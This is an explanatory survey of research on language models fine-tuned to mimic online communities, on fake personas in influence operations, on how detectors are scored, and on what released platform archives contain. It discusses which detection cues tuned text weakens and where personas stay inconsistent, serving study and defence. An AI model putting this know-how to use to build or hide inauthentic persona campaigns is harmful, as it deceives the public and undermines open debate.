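# Language models tuned to online communities, fake personas, and what influence-operation archives show about detection

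## Fake personas, tuned language models and how detection is measured

An influence operation is an organised, deceptive effort to sway public debate for a strategic goal. Governments, political parties, companies and firms that sell the service all run them. On social media, these operations usually work through personas, which are invented identities with a name, a history, opinions and a writing style. Until recently, people had to write each persona's posts. A language model can now write them, and after further training on one online community's posts, it can write much as that community's members do. Whether anyone can still tell the personas from the members depends on evidence other than the writing.

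### Deception without a false statement

In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) count any attempt to change what a chosen group of people thinks as an influence operation if it relies on secrecy or deception. The definition applies whether or not the message is true, and regardless of who spreads it. They report that Meta and Twitter had removed well over a hundred such operations, from dozens of countries, since 2016.

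Platforms use the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for accounts that work together while misleading others about who runs them. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy reserves the term for sophisticated cases in which false identities are central and the operators try to evade detection or to look authentic. Meta applies the rule regardless of content or ideology. An earlier wording also required that the operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate", but Meta has since dropped that condition.

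Fake personas can be used for astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. *Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to Lloyd Bentsen, a US senator from Texas, though it does not vouch for the story. In 1985 Bentsen received a pile of letters against a plan to raise alcohol taxes, and remarked that a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf, a brand of synthetic grass. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) defines political astroturfing as a centrally coordinated disinformation campaign whose participants pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently. They hide both who they are and their connection to one another. Astroturfing differs from spam because a spammer mostly wants a click, whereas an astroturfer wants to create a false sense that a group already agrees, according to *Detecting and Tracking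 the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams* (2010).

The word "disinformation" in that definition is a little misleading, because the double pretence doesn't require a false statement. One example is the Chinese government's "50c party", the nickname for people who post on its behalf as if they were ordinary citizens. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) analysed leaked emails from one district's Internet Propaganda Office and recovered 43,757 such posts. They estimate that about 448 million are written each year nationwide. Roughly 80% of the leaked posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans, expressions of gratitude and tributes to martyrs. In a random sample of 200 that they coded by hand, none argued with the government's critics, although nearly all journalists, academics and other users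 had assumed that this was how the writers spent their time.

Fact-checking compares a statement with the evidence, but no post in an astroturfing campaign states the campaign's false claim, which is that many separate people each came to the same view. A tribute to martyrs, for example, gives a fact-checker nothing to check. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) make the same point in *When Detection Fails*, where they argue that the deception lies in the inauthenticity of the apparent crowd and conclude that the usual methods of disinformation detection don't work against it. According to Alloing and colleagues, a group that poses as an individual to post a genuine message is astroturfing, while a politician who publishes disinformation under their own name is not. Many operations also lie, and fact-checkers can catch those lies, but doing so doesn't expose the fake crowd.

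### What tuning changes, and what it imitates

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from the text before it. Its predictions depend on a very large set of numbers called weights. In pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights to reduce its prediction errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for leading systems. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of texts, at a far smaller scale. It shifts the model's predictions towards those texts while preserving most of its grammar and general knowledge. An ordinary chat assistant asked to comment on a new bus lane will probably write a tidy, balanced paragraph. A community-tuned model, which is fine-tuned on posts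 from a single online community such as a cycling forum, is more likely to write a short, irritable comment with an abbreviation that only cyclists know.

"Writes like a real user" can mean several things, and results for one of them do not carry over to the others. Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned models on tweets about random topics, so their models learned the general style of the platform. The untuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote overly long tweets full of emojis, and fine-tuning largely fixed both problems. That is enough to blend in on Twitter generally, but not to sound like a regular member of a particular community there.

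A community's style includes its jargon, its running jokes and whatever its members no longer bother to explain. It also depends on where the community's boundaries are drawn. In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Hosio and colleagues (2026) adapted models to groups of users from 112 subreddits, the topic forums of the site Reddit. They tried five ways of grouping the users, including by the forum they post in, the similarity of what they write and who interacts with whom. The more closely a grouping matched subreddit membership, the easier it was to identify the adapted models with their groups.

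Imitating one particular person looks hardest. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave models a few writing samples from each of more than 400 everyday authors and found that the models still struggled to reproduce each person's style and tended to revert to a generic one. Human readers may not notice. Authorship verification, in which a program judges whether two texts come from the same writer, is a stricter test, and the evidence on whether models can evade it is mixed. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) found that prompting alone is not enough, but *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors* (2026) cites more strategic attacks that succeeded at impersonation in up to 78% of attempts.

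Most fake personas are invented people, so their posts only have to read like those of a plausible community member, which is easier than imitating a named individual. This gets harder over time, because a persona with two years of posts has to sound like the same person throughout, and a model that writes like the community's average will not necessarily do that.

### Where the cues are

A detector is a program that scores how likely a post, an account or a group of accounts is to be generated or inauthentic. It can use three kinds of cues: language, timing and behaviour, and network ties.

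Language cues are features of the text itself, from statistical patterns in word choice to single slips. Goldstein and colleagues say that accounts like those of Russia's Internet Research Agency can be exposed by a misused idiom, a repeated grammatical error, or a backtick where a native writer would type an apostrophe. Timing and behaviour cues cover when and how often an account posts, which application it uses and how old it is. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) found that campaign accounts were busiest in office hours and quieter on days off, while ordinary users were more active in the evening. Network ties are the links an account makes by reposting, replying to or mentioning other accounts, or by sharing the same material as they do. Researchers often use these ties to build a similarity network, a graph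 that connects accounts whose actions are unusually alike. Schoch and colleagues connected two accounts if both had posted or reposted the same message within a minute of each other.

All of this can be done with ordinary data. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) matches 26 archives with control accounts. An archive is a released dataset of posts and accounts that a platform removed and attributed to an operation. Control accounts are presumed genuine and collected for comparison. The fields for each post cover all three families and include its text, its time, the account's creation date, the account it reposts, and its hashtags, links and mentions.

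Seckin and colleagues also sort existing detectors by whether they judge a single post, judge a whole account, or search for groups of accounts acting together. This level is a separate choice from the type of cue, and the same kind of evidence can be worthless at one level and strong at another.

| | Single post | Whole account | Group of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | An odd idiom; statistical traces of generation | A manner of writing that holds steady, or drifts, over months | The same or nearly the same text from many accounts |
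| Timing and behaviour | One timestamp, which is close to nothing | Office-hours posting; regular days off | Accounts that fall silent and resume together |
| Network ties | The account it reposts or answers | Whom the account habitually amplifies | A dense cluster in a similarity network |

Moving to the right in the table gives a detector more evidence, because a thousand tweets contain more text than one and some patterns appear only across accounts. It also adds a source of error. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disinformation*, point out that apparent coordination can arise spontaneously, as when thousands of people post about the same event in the same hour. They therefore advise gathering evidence about content, actors and coordination, and then asking whether anyone has disclosed the activity. Disclosure matters because openly partisan campaigning can be highly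 coordinated without deceiving anyone.

### Generated text and false accounts

Whether a text was generated and whether an account is what it claims to be are separate questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to the first for an answer to the second. A nurse who writes shaky English may ask a model to polish a complaint about hospital parking, and the account is still honest. A paid troll may type every word by hand. King and colleagues searched extensively for signs of automation in the 43,757 50c posts and concluded that a specific person, nearly always a government employee, had written each one. A perfect detector of generated text would therefore have flagged none of them.

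Some of the accounts in their material belonged to real people, apparently using their own names, who put up the posts the government had asked for in between posts about their children, pop stars and sports teams. These accounts were what they claimed to be, except that they were not independent. Identity checks would not catch them, and a single post would probably not reveal them either.

Dawkins and colleagues treat machine authorship as an important signal of inauthenticity. This is reasonable if machine authorship is taken as a signal and not as proof, but it becomes less useful as more honest users let models draft their posts. Machine authorship and fake accounts are also verified differently. In experiments on generated text, researchers know which text is machine-written because they produced it. To establish which accounts are fake, they depend on a platform's attribution or, occasionally,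 a leak. A high score at detecting machine-written text is therefore weak evidence that a detector can identify fake accounts.

### Reading a detector's score

In a set of 10,000 accounts where 100 belong to an operation, the base rate, or share of accounts that are inauthentic, is 1%. If a detector flags 80 of those 100 accounts and 99 of the 9,900 genuine ones, its true positive rate, the share of inauthentic accounts it catches, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of genuine accounts it wrongly flags, is 1%. Its accuracy, the share of all accounts it classifies correctly, is 9,881 out of 10,000, or 98.8%.

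That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that never flags anybody would score 99%. Similarly, King and colleagues point out that a useless model predicting that no pair of countries was at war in any year since the Second World War would be about 99.9% accurate.

The error rates in the example are close to real ones. In a comparison between two groups of equal size, Schoch and colleagues' one-minute rule flagged more than 80% of the accounts in the Internet Research Agency's US campaign and around 1% of ordinary users. In the imagined population of 10,000, the same rates produce 179 flags, of which 80 are correct, so more than half of the flagged accounts belong to genuine people. If only one account in a thousand is inauthentic, about 7% of the same detector's flags are correct.

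Most detectors give each case a score, and someone then chooses the threshold above which cases are flagged. AUC (the area under a curve that plots true positives against false positives) doesn't depend on that threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. If two fake accounts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two genuine ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the fake account scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75.

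AUC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing studies but misleading for anyone who has to act on the flags. A detector that ranks half the fakes above every genuine account and scatters the other half randomly among them has an AUC of 0.75, and it catches about half the fakes at a false positive rate of 1%. Another detector might raise every fake's score slightly, so that the scores of fakes and genuine accounts form two equal bell curves a little under one standard deviation apart. Its AUC is also 0.75, but it catches fewer than one fake in ten at the same false positive rate. This is why some studies, including that of Dawkins and colleagues, report the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate of 1%.

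Good generated text weakens some of these cues more than others. Goldstein and colleagues expected it to make operations harder to discover, because investigators had often found them through copied-and-pasted text and a model can word every post differently. This would weaken the cues in the language row of the table. An operator with an excellent model still has to open accounts, choose when to post and amplify other accounts, though software may eventually handle these tasks too.

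## How a model is fitted to a community and how close it comes

Before researchers can tune a model to a community, they have to decide who belongs to it. On Reddit, they can mostly go by who posts in a forum. On Twitter, now X, they infer membership from behaviour, often from reposts. They link accounts that repost each other, then use a clustering program to find groups with many more links inside them than random reposting would produce. People mostly repost what they like or agree with, so the accounts in a group tend to share an interest or a point of view.

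The posts of a cluster's members become the training examples. At each point in a post, the model gives every possible next word a probability. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is large when the words that actually came next had low probabilities:

loss = −Σ log p(word | preceding words)

The loss for a post is the sum of the losses for its words. With natural logarithms, a word with a probability of 0.02 adds 3.9, and a word with a probability of 0.2 adds 1.6. Tuning changes the model's weights in small steps to lower this total. After "day three and I'm finally in", a general model might favour "bed" or "town", while a model tuned on posts about the low-carbohydrate keto diet would favour "ketosis", the state that dieters are trying to reach. The loss doesn't measure whether a post is true or consistent with what its author wrote last month.

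The cheaper alternative is to leave the model's weights unchanged and put some of the community's posts in the prompt, the text a model reads before it writes. The model can imitate patterns in those posts, but only while they stay in the prompt. A prompt also has limited room, whereas tuning can use every post the researchers have collected. But a prompt can include posts written after a tuned model's training data ends, even one from this morning.

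### Partisan models and a US survey

Community-tuned models of this kind go back to *CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022), which was meant to let Republicans and Democrats look up each other's views. The researchers tuned one copy of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on 4.7 million tweets by Republicans and another on the same number by Democrats. They classed users as partisans if they followed politicians from only one party. When the models completed a sentence describing Anthony Fauci, a prominent US government doctor during the pandemic, the most likely words were "hero" for the Democratic model and "liar" and "joke" for the Republican model.

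The models were tested against an American National Election Studies survey from April 2020, in which 3,080 adults rated 30 public figures and social groups from 0 to 100. Each model wrote a thousand statements about each of the 30, and a separate program scored how positive they were. The party whose model was more positive about a person or group was predicted to like them more. All the training tweets predate the survey, so the models could not have picked up reactions to it.

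The predictions were right 97.3% of the time, averaged over five runs, which is about one miss in 30. Simpler methods did nearly as well. Searching the tweets for each surname or group name and scoring the results gave 93.3%, or two misses. The larger GPT-3, untuned, also scored 93.3% when the researchers had it answer as a member of each party. Always answering "Democrats" would have scored 70%. The test was also coarse, since it covered only which party was warmer towards, say, Joe Biden, and not by how much or why.

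In the outputs that Jiang and colleagues checked, 65% of the Republican model's statements and 70% of the Democratic model's already appeared in the training tweets. Such copying does little harm when the aim is to measure average opinion, but it means the survey result is not evidence that the models could write new posts in a partisan's voice.

### Six communities that talk about food and weight

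Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, tested the writing itself. They collected 2.6 million tweets about dieting, body image and eating disorders from 557,000 users, clustered the users by who retweeted whom, and sorted the clusters into six communities: one promoting eating disorders, one opposing them, and four centred on keto, weight loss drugs, body image and healthy living. They then tuned a separate copy of Meta's Llama-3 on each community, using 2,900 to 10,000 posts for each. For comparison, they gave an untuned copy 250 shortened posts from that community in its prompt.

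Both versions wrote posts on the same 27 topics. Few of these topics came up in the training posts, because the researchers had removed hashtags, which contained most of the topic words. They also discarded posts from the tuned version that closely resembled real ones. The copying seen in CommunityLM therefore cannot explain the results.

Chu and colleagues first measured the match with a classifier, which they trained on real posts to identify the community a post came from. It scored 0.74 on real posts it had not seen, 0.53 on the tuned models' posts and 0.40 on the prompted model's. Guessing among the six communities would score about 0.17. Tuning closed a little over a third of the gap between prompted and real text. This may understate how well the tuned models did, because real communities discuss different subjects, which the classifier could use as clues. The generated posts covered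 the same 27 topics for every community, so the classifier had to rely more on each community's way of writing.

The second measure compared meaning. A program turned each post into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each set of posts then forms a cloud of points. The Fréchet distance compares the centres and spreads of two clouds, and it is zero when both match. These are the distances that Chu and colleagues found between each community's real posts and the generated ones:

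| Community | Prompted with examples | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes eating disorders | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| Body image | 1.25 | 0.74 |
| Keto and diet | 1.19 | 0.50 |
| Opposes eating disorders | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Healthy lifestyle and weight loss | 1.11 | 0.82 |
| Weight loss drugs | 0.90 | 1.99 |

Tuning brought the posts closer in five communities, more than halving the distance for keto, but it more than doubled the distance for weight loss drugs. Chu and colleagues do not explain the exception. The fixed topics might have contributed, since they included slang from circles that promote eating disorders, which people discussing prescription drugs may never use. But the prompted model had to write about the same topics and came much closer. Tuning can therefore move a model away from its target, and this could go unnoticed unless each community is checked separately. The table does not include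 the distance between two halves of the same community's real posts, which would show how low a near-perfect imitation could score.

Posts from the tuned models also came closer to the real ones in emotional tone and in toxicity for most communities. The most toxic community was the one that opposes eating disorders.

Finally, an annotator who knew these communities read 300 pairs of posts, each with one tuned and one prompted post on the same topic, and picked the one that better fitted the community. The annotator considered slang, recurring themes, capitalisation and coherence, and chose the tuned post in 248 pairs (83%). This is clear evidence that tuning beat prompting with 250 shortened examples, though a longer prompt might have done better. It does not show that the annotator would have mistaken a tuned post for a real one, because no pair contained a real post.

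### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*, Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025) tuned an older Llama model on 16 mostly political subreddits. They then asked people to rate how human various replies seemed, including real ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. The tuned model's replies averaged 3.87 when it also had the thread's title and forum, and the real replies averaged 3.71. But only 16 people took part, and they rated replies to just ten comments. The paper also gives two incompatible descriptions of how the model was trained. The result makes it plausible that tuned replies can pass as human with casual readers, but the evidence is far too weak to show that they seem more human than real ones.

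Later work on communities has found that tuning helps, but the imitation is still rough. In a study by Ghaffari and colleagues, tuning by subreddit reduced perplexity from 58 to 38. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. A classifier used to identify which community the generated text imitated scored 0.26, while guessing among the ten communities would score 0.10. The 0.26 is not directly comparable with the 0.53 in the diet study, because Ghaffari and colleagues tuned one small model on the ten communities together, and all the subreddits dealt with urban life.

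They also found that the model based on subreddits, whose text was easy to identify, wrote the least realistic text overall of the tuned models. When they grouped users by the similarity of their writing instead, the text became more natural and harder to identify. The subreddit model may have exaggerated what sets a forum apart and reproduced too little of the ordinary chat that fills most of it.

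Without tuning, even large models know less about particular communities than their fluency suggests. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) gave 17 models a description of a subreddit and asked which of several comments, usually about four, its members would prefer. The best model was right 40% of the time. Accuracy was lower for small communities, presumably because the models had seen less of their text in pre-training. Tuning has the most to add for these communities, but they also supply fewer posts to tune on.

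In one study, models tuned to imitate particular people's replies came much closer in English than in German. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (Münker, Schwager and Rettinger, 2025) compared generated replies with those X users had written, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for shared words and phrases. Tuning raised the score from 0.02 to 0.24 in English, but only from 0.005 to 0.02 in German. The English collection held nearly a hundred times as many replies, which could explain the difference.

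A follow-up with equal numbers of users suggests this isn't the whole explanation. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, trained models on 3,800 users in each of three languages. In English, tuning brought the replies closer to the real ones in both wording and meaning. In German, it improved the wording but barely changed the closeness in meaning. In Luxembourgish, the replies came to match the real ones in length and shared more of their phrases, but moved further from them in meaning. Schwager and colleagues attribute this partly to the training loss, which rewards matching the next word and so encourages surface mimicry.

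Their English results also show that most of the improvement came from learning how people reply on X, and little from information about the individual user. Without that information, an untuned model's replies had an average embedding distance of 0.615 from the real ones. Tuning alone reduced the distance to 0.418, and adding the user's earlier replies and a short biography reduced it only to 0.397.

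In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine openly available models imitate users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. Examples of a user's writing and relevant earlier posts made the replies more human-like for nearly all the models, while tuning helped some and hurt others. This mixed result need not contradict the case for tuning, because Pagan and colleagues added tuning on top of the examples, whereas Chu and colleagues compared tuning with examples. Pagan and colleagues also measured whether a classifier could separate machine text from human text, rather than whether the text sounded like one community or another. The classifier usually could, and *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) likewise reports that tuned models remain distinguishable, although they consistently beat prompted ones.

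In the experiments of Pagan and colleagues, the replies that sounded most human were also less similar in meaning to what the real user had said. On Reddit, the median similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20. This is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to predict someone's opinion, but it may hardly matter to an operator, since an invented person has no real reply to match.

Most of the tuned models in this work have only three to eight billion weights, and the leading systems of 2026 might imitate people better. Size alone may not be enough, though, since Pagan and colleagues found that a model with 70 billion weights sounded no more human than much smaller ones.

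### Keeping up a persona

These tests mostly score single posts, or thousands of posts pooled together. They can show that a model has picked up a group's vocabulary, tone and usual opinions, but a persona also needs a consistent life story. A model tuned on the keto community might write one post as a student and the next as a grandmother, or report six years on the diet on Monday and a first week on Tuesday. Those posts could be an excellent sample of the community and still be implausible as the history of one account.

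Chu and colleagues used each tweet as a separate training example, with nothing to connect it to its author's other tweets, so the loss could not reward consistency between them. The tuned model learned the mixture of members but was not trained to keep writing as one of them. Its weights also don't change as it writes, so it keeps no memory of what it has claimed in earlier posts unless someone includes them in its input.

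Some aspects of a persona are easier to keep consistent. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, prompted four small models to reply to Reddit threads as eight political characters. A language model of the same type as one of the four scored the replies a little over 4 out of 5 for keeping to the assigned style, tone and political position. Each reply stood alone, so the experiment tested whether the models could keep to a character's voice, but not whether they could keep the character's life story consistent across replies.

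*Point of Order* (2025) comes closer to testing whether a model stays in character over time. It tuned models on the words of real speakers in civic meetings and then simulated whole sessions, including a school board meeting and a court hearing. With tuning, the simulated speakers generally drifted out of character less as a session went on. But everyone in a meeting has a fixed role, and the model can draw on the preceding dialogue, while an online persona may have to remember an eight-month-old remark about a sick dog. Schwager and colleagues list consistency over prolonged interaction as still needing testing.

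*Handle with CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) compared the reactions of 207 Reddit communities to 2,166 news articles from 2020 with comments from two versions of Google's Gemini, which were prompted but not tuned. Telling the models which community they were writing for made their output match the communities' overall attitudes much better, but it did little for reactions to particular articles. On those, the newer model matched the community's attitude in 63% of cases with the community's name and 59% without it, and the older model did not improve.

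The older model could match the community's overall rate of sarcasm and still use sarcasm in the wrong places. About 22% of the real reactions were sarcastic, compared with 37% of the model's comments when it had no information about the community. Adding a description of the community and an instruction to reason step by step lowered the model's rate to 22%, but it then matched the tone of individual reactions less often than before. Tuning might help with this, but a model tuned on last year's posts would still need information about this week's events.

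Relations with other members are even harder to learn from text. When Ghaffari and colleagues grouped users by who replied to whom, the classifier could barely recognise the groups in the tuned models' output, scoring 0.17 against 0.10 for guessing. How people write evidently reveals little about whom they talk to. A forum regular has friends who defend them, people who remember their last post and old quarrels. None of these experiments tested whether a model could form or maintain such ties.

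Chu and colleagues warn that a community's slang, topics and moods shift over time, and that a tuned model may no longer fit the current discussion. The posts they studied date from October 2022 to March 2023, so a persona that still wrote in that style today might sound dated.

### Uses and warnings

The researchers had legitimate reasons to build these models. Jiang and colleagues hoped that partisans would use theirs to learn what the other side thinks, though they called it "no substitute for deeper engagement with a community". They worried that a model might erase individual voices, but their discussion of ethics does not mention impersonation. Münker and colleagues want to use simulated users to test platform changes, such as a different way of ranking posts, without experimenting on real people.

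Chu and colleagues, who had public health and moderation in mind, gave their tuned models a standard eating-disorder questionnaire. On a scale of concern about body image, the model for the pro-eating-disorder community scored 45, the keto model 33 and the model for the anti-eating-disorder community 13. The order is believable, and a high score for an apparently ordinary diet community could be a useful early warning. But the researchers had no answers from actual members to check the scores against, because they considered a survey impractical and potentially unethical. They also acknowledge that labelling a whole community as ill could lead to unfair bans or make people afraid to talk.

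The same paper warns that malicious actors could use the method to extract and amplify harmful material, and its researchers planned to share their code only with people who had a legitimate purpose. Schwager and colleagues name a more specific risk, coordinated inauthentic behaviour. They point out that an adversary would not need to take over anyone's account, because public posting histories provide enough material for a convincing imitation.

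Olejnik argues that restricting access to models will not stop this, because small ones already run on ordinary computers. He says defenders should instead examine conversations and the infrastructure behind a campaign. He also suggests that personas may be detectable because they are too consistent. This is compatible with the gaps in memory, since a persona can keep the same tone and opinions through every argument and still contradict itself about where it lives.

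## What the released archives contain and what they can show

Researchers who test fake-account detectors rely mostly on released archives, because platforms keep the best evidence of who runs an account. Twitter released most of these archives between 2018 and 2022.

### From a congressional inquiry to Twitter's archive

The first releases came out of inquiries into Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election. The Internet Research Agency, a "troll farm" in St Petersburg, had run accounts and pages that posed as American. In November 2017, Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee published a list of 2,752 Twitter accounts that Twitter had linked to the agency, and a sample of the agency's Facebook ads. They released the full set of ads in 2018. Seckin and colleagues count 3,517 ads, while the Democrats' *Exposing Russia's Effort to Sow Discord Online* gives 3,519.

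The agency's Facebook ads reached more than 11.4 million Americans. Its pages also published 80,000 unpaid posts, which reached more than 126 million, but the 2018 release does not include those posts.

In April 2018 Reddit named 944 accounts that it suspected of belonging to the agency. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* reported that Reddit suspended the accounts but left their pages up so that anyone could read their histories. According to Gizmodo, 662 of the 944 had a karma score of zero, meaning they had gained nothing overall from other users' votes.

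Twitter went much further that October, releasing everything it had kept from 3,841 accounts tied to the agency and 770 that it linked less firmly to Iran. The release held over 10 million tweets and 2 million images and videos. Early in 2019 the company added sets from Bangladesh, Iran, Russia and Venezuela, and more followed every year. By 2021 it had disclosed data on more than 85,000 accounts, according to Twitter's *Disclosing networks of state-linked information operations*. Twitter's *Disclosing state-linked information operations we've removed* describes one of the last public additions, which covered 3,465 accounts in eight operations from countries including Mexico, Tanzania and China. X says the final public archive held 37 datasets from 17 countries, with more than 200 million posts.

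Even this archive omits some of the suspended accounts. In a statement that HSToday reproduced, Twitter said it had suspended a Saudi network of more than 88,000 accounts but would release only the core accounts and a random sample of the rest. It wanted to protect people whose accounts the operators might have hijacked, and researchers had asked it to filter out unrelated spam.

### What a record holds

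Each record in the version that Seckin and colleagues prepared describes one post and the account that posted it. A record might show that an account created in March 2016, with 312 followers and a profile about faith and football, used a particular application to repost a particular tweet at 14:02 on a Tuesday. With enough of these records, a researcher can reconstruct when an account was active each day and find other accounts that reposted the same tweet.

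Some details in the archives are hashed, meaning that a fixed string of characters replaces the original. Twitter hashed the names and account numbers of accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers because it might have included genuine users by mistake. Seckin and colleagues hashed more, including links and the names of posting applications. A researcher can still see that two accounts shared the same link or used the same application, but not which link or application it was.

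The archives contain none of the platform's own technical evidence. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* lists IP addresses, login patterns and device information among the signals that only platforms could see. DiResta worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses of removed networks between 2019 and 2024. Technical signals might convince Twitter that a network operated from China, but they did not always establish who ran it or whether the Chinese government directed it. Outside researchers sometimes, but not always, found evidence on other platforms that supported Twitter's conclusions.

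Posts deleted before a release are missing too, which matters because some operations delete posts to avoid detection. Much of the surrounding conversation is also missing, because when a fake account replied to a real person, the record identifies that person's post but does not include its text. Twitter's archive includes only the Twitter accounts of an operation that also ran on Facebook and Reddit.

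The archive also includes many posts unrelated to any operation. Twitter released each account's whole timeline, and some accounts were used for ordinary purposes before an operator hijacked or repurposed them. Partly for this reason, one Chinese dataset spans twelve years. ASPI, an Australian think tank, tried to isolate the relevant tweets by keeping only those from the period before each account's last one. Commercial tweets remained because some accounts were advertising while they took part in the operation. A detector trained on every post in the archive would learn to classify some of those adverts as propaganda.

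### How access closed

Twitter ended public releases in early 2022 and moved to a consortium of approved academics, journalists and civil society researchers, who would receive the data unhashed. On 26 October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought Twitter, the consortium got six datasets on networks that had targeted the US midterm elections, three linked to China and three to Iran. DiResta's team published its analysis within a week and found that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets had received no likes. Within months, by DiResta's account, cooperation between platforms and researchers had become politically toxic in the United States.

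Musk's company also ended free research access to Twitter's API, the interface through which programs could request posts in bulk. iTnews' *X restructuring curtails disinformation research* reported, based on interviews and a survey, that researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies. The closure also affected older datasets, many of which contained only post ID numbers that nobody could turn back into text without the API.

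X's page about the consortium offers the hashed archive for download, but Seckin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the original data was no longer public. Their version is available on request to academic institutions, except those in seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran. To comply with the platform's terms, they ask each researcher to download no more than one file a day. At that rate, one researcher would need almost two years to download all 703 files.

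In 2026 X still announces removals, but it discloses much less about them. In August it said it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, of which 200 were posting about AI and energy policy (Nitzberg 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). DiResta points out that the company did not explain what the rest had been doing. In October X suspended 13,000 accounts that it linked to Iran, China and Russia, but it did not say how many were linked to each country (Sunil 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*). Anyone with a registered developer account can still use X's API, but NetLab UFRJ's *X/Twitter* concludes that the API's cost limits what researchers can do.

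Researchers can also seek data under Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to give vetted researchers access to publicly accessible data to study risks such as those to elections and public debate. The European Commission fined X €120 million for failing to provide enough access, and it has preliminarily found Meta and TikTok in breach as well. Their research tools, the Meta Content Library and the TikTok Research API, return only part of what users see.

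Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, measured how much data is missing from the tools platforms offer researchers. They set up test accounts that scrolled through Instagram before the 2024 US election and TikTok before the 2025 German election, and saved everything the platforms sent to the browser. They then looked for the same posts, more than 4,000 of them, through the research tools. Up to about half of the posts were missing, as was up to about 83% of the accompanying data. For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 pieces of information, while Meta's API for researchers supplied 100 of them and its web page for researchers supplied 14. Meta and TikTok have revised their rules several times since then, so the figures may have changed.

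Gaps like these especially hamper the study of coordination, because a link between two accounts shows up only if the data includes the matching posts from both. If half of all posts were missing at random, a researcher would see both posts in a matching pair only a quarter of the time. Meta also replaces account and post identifiers with its own codes, which makes them hard to match with a list from elsewhere. Even perfect access under Article 40(12) would supply public posts without labels, so a researcher could find suspicious accounts but would have no confirmed cases to check them against. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (October 2026) still tested detection on labelled archive data.

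### Ordinary accounts for comparison

An archive that contains only fake accounts cannot show what is unusual about them, because genuine users can also look coordinated when they react to the same event. Researchers need control accounts to tell fake accounts from genuine ones.

A disagreement about cooperation between governments shows how much this matters. Wang and colleagues had reported that operations from thirteen states were interacting strategically with one another. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, checked the claim against control accounts. For each account they calculated how suspicious its engagement with another country's accounts was:

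suspiciousness = (n / all the account's reposts) × (n / all the other country's original posts)

Here n is the number of times the account reposted the other country's accounts. An account that made 50 reposts, 10 of them from a foreign operation with 200 original posts, scores 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. Pantè and colleagues did the same for replies and measured how similar accounts from different countries were in what they shared and wrote. They then tested whether the operations' accounts tended to score higher than the controls.

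Before that comparison, some pairs of countries had looked suspicious, including Qatar on one side and Egypt and the United Arab Emirates on the other. Across 197 tests, however, Pantè and colleagues found no statistically significant sign of coordination between any two states. For Qatar and the Egypt/UAE operation, the p-values were 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies, so genuine users talking about the same subjects could easily have produced the same pattern. Some contact between the two sides was also to be expected, because the operation run from Egypt and the UAE was aimed partly at Qatar. The tests do not prove that no states cooperated, and the Qatari set has only 29 accounts, but the evidence for the earlier claim of coordination disappeared once it was compared with a baseline.

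How well a detector appears to work also depends on the controls. Seckin and colleagues list earlier studies that compared operations with members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament, with academics, or with random accounts. A detector that separates trolls from members of Parliament might still fail to separate them from ordinary people who argue about politics. Guo and Vosoughi, in *A Large-Scale Longitudinal Multimodal Dataset of State-Backed Information Operations on Twitter*, came closer to a fair comparison by using tweets on similar topics from the same period as controls, but they drew these from a 1% sample of Twitter.

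Seckin and colleagues built their controls while the API was still open. For each of 26 campaigns, which Twitter had attributed to 16 state actors, they collected every hashtag that the campaign's accounts had used. They then looked for controls among other accounts that had used one of those hashtags on the same day as a campaign account. They saved up to 100 of each control account's posts from that day, on any subject, which gave them more than 13 million posts by 303,000 accounts. Because these posts include whatever else people wrote that day, a detector cannot succeed merely by separating political posts from posts on everyday subjects.

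### Where the comparison breaks down

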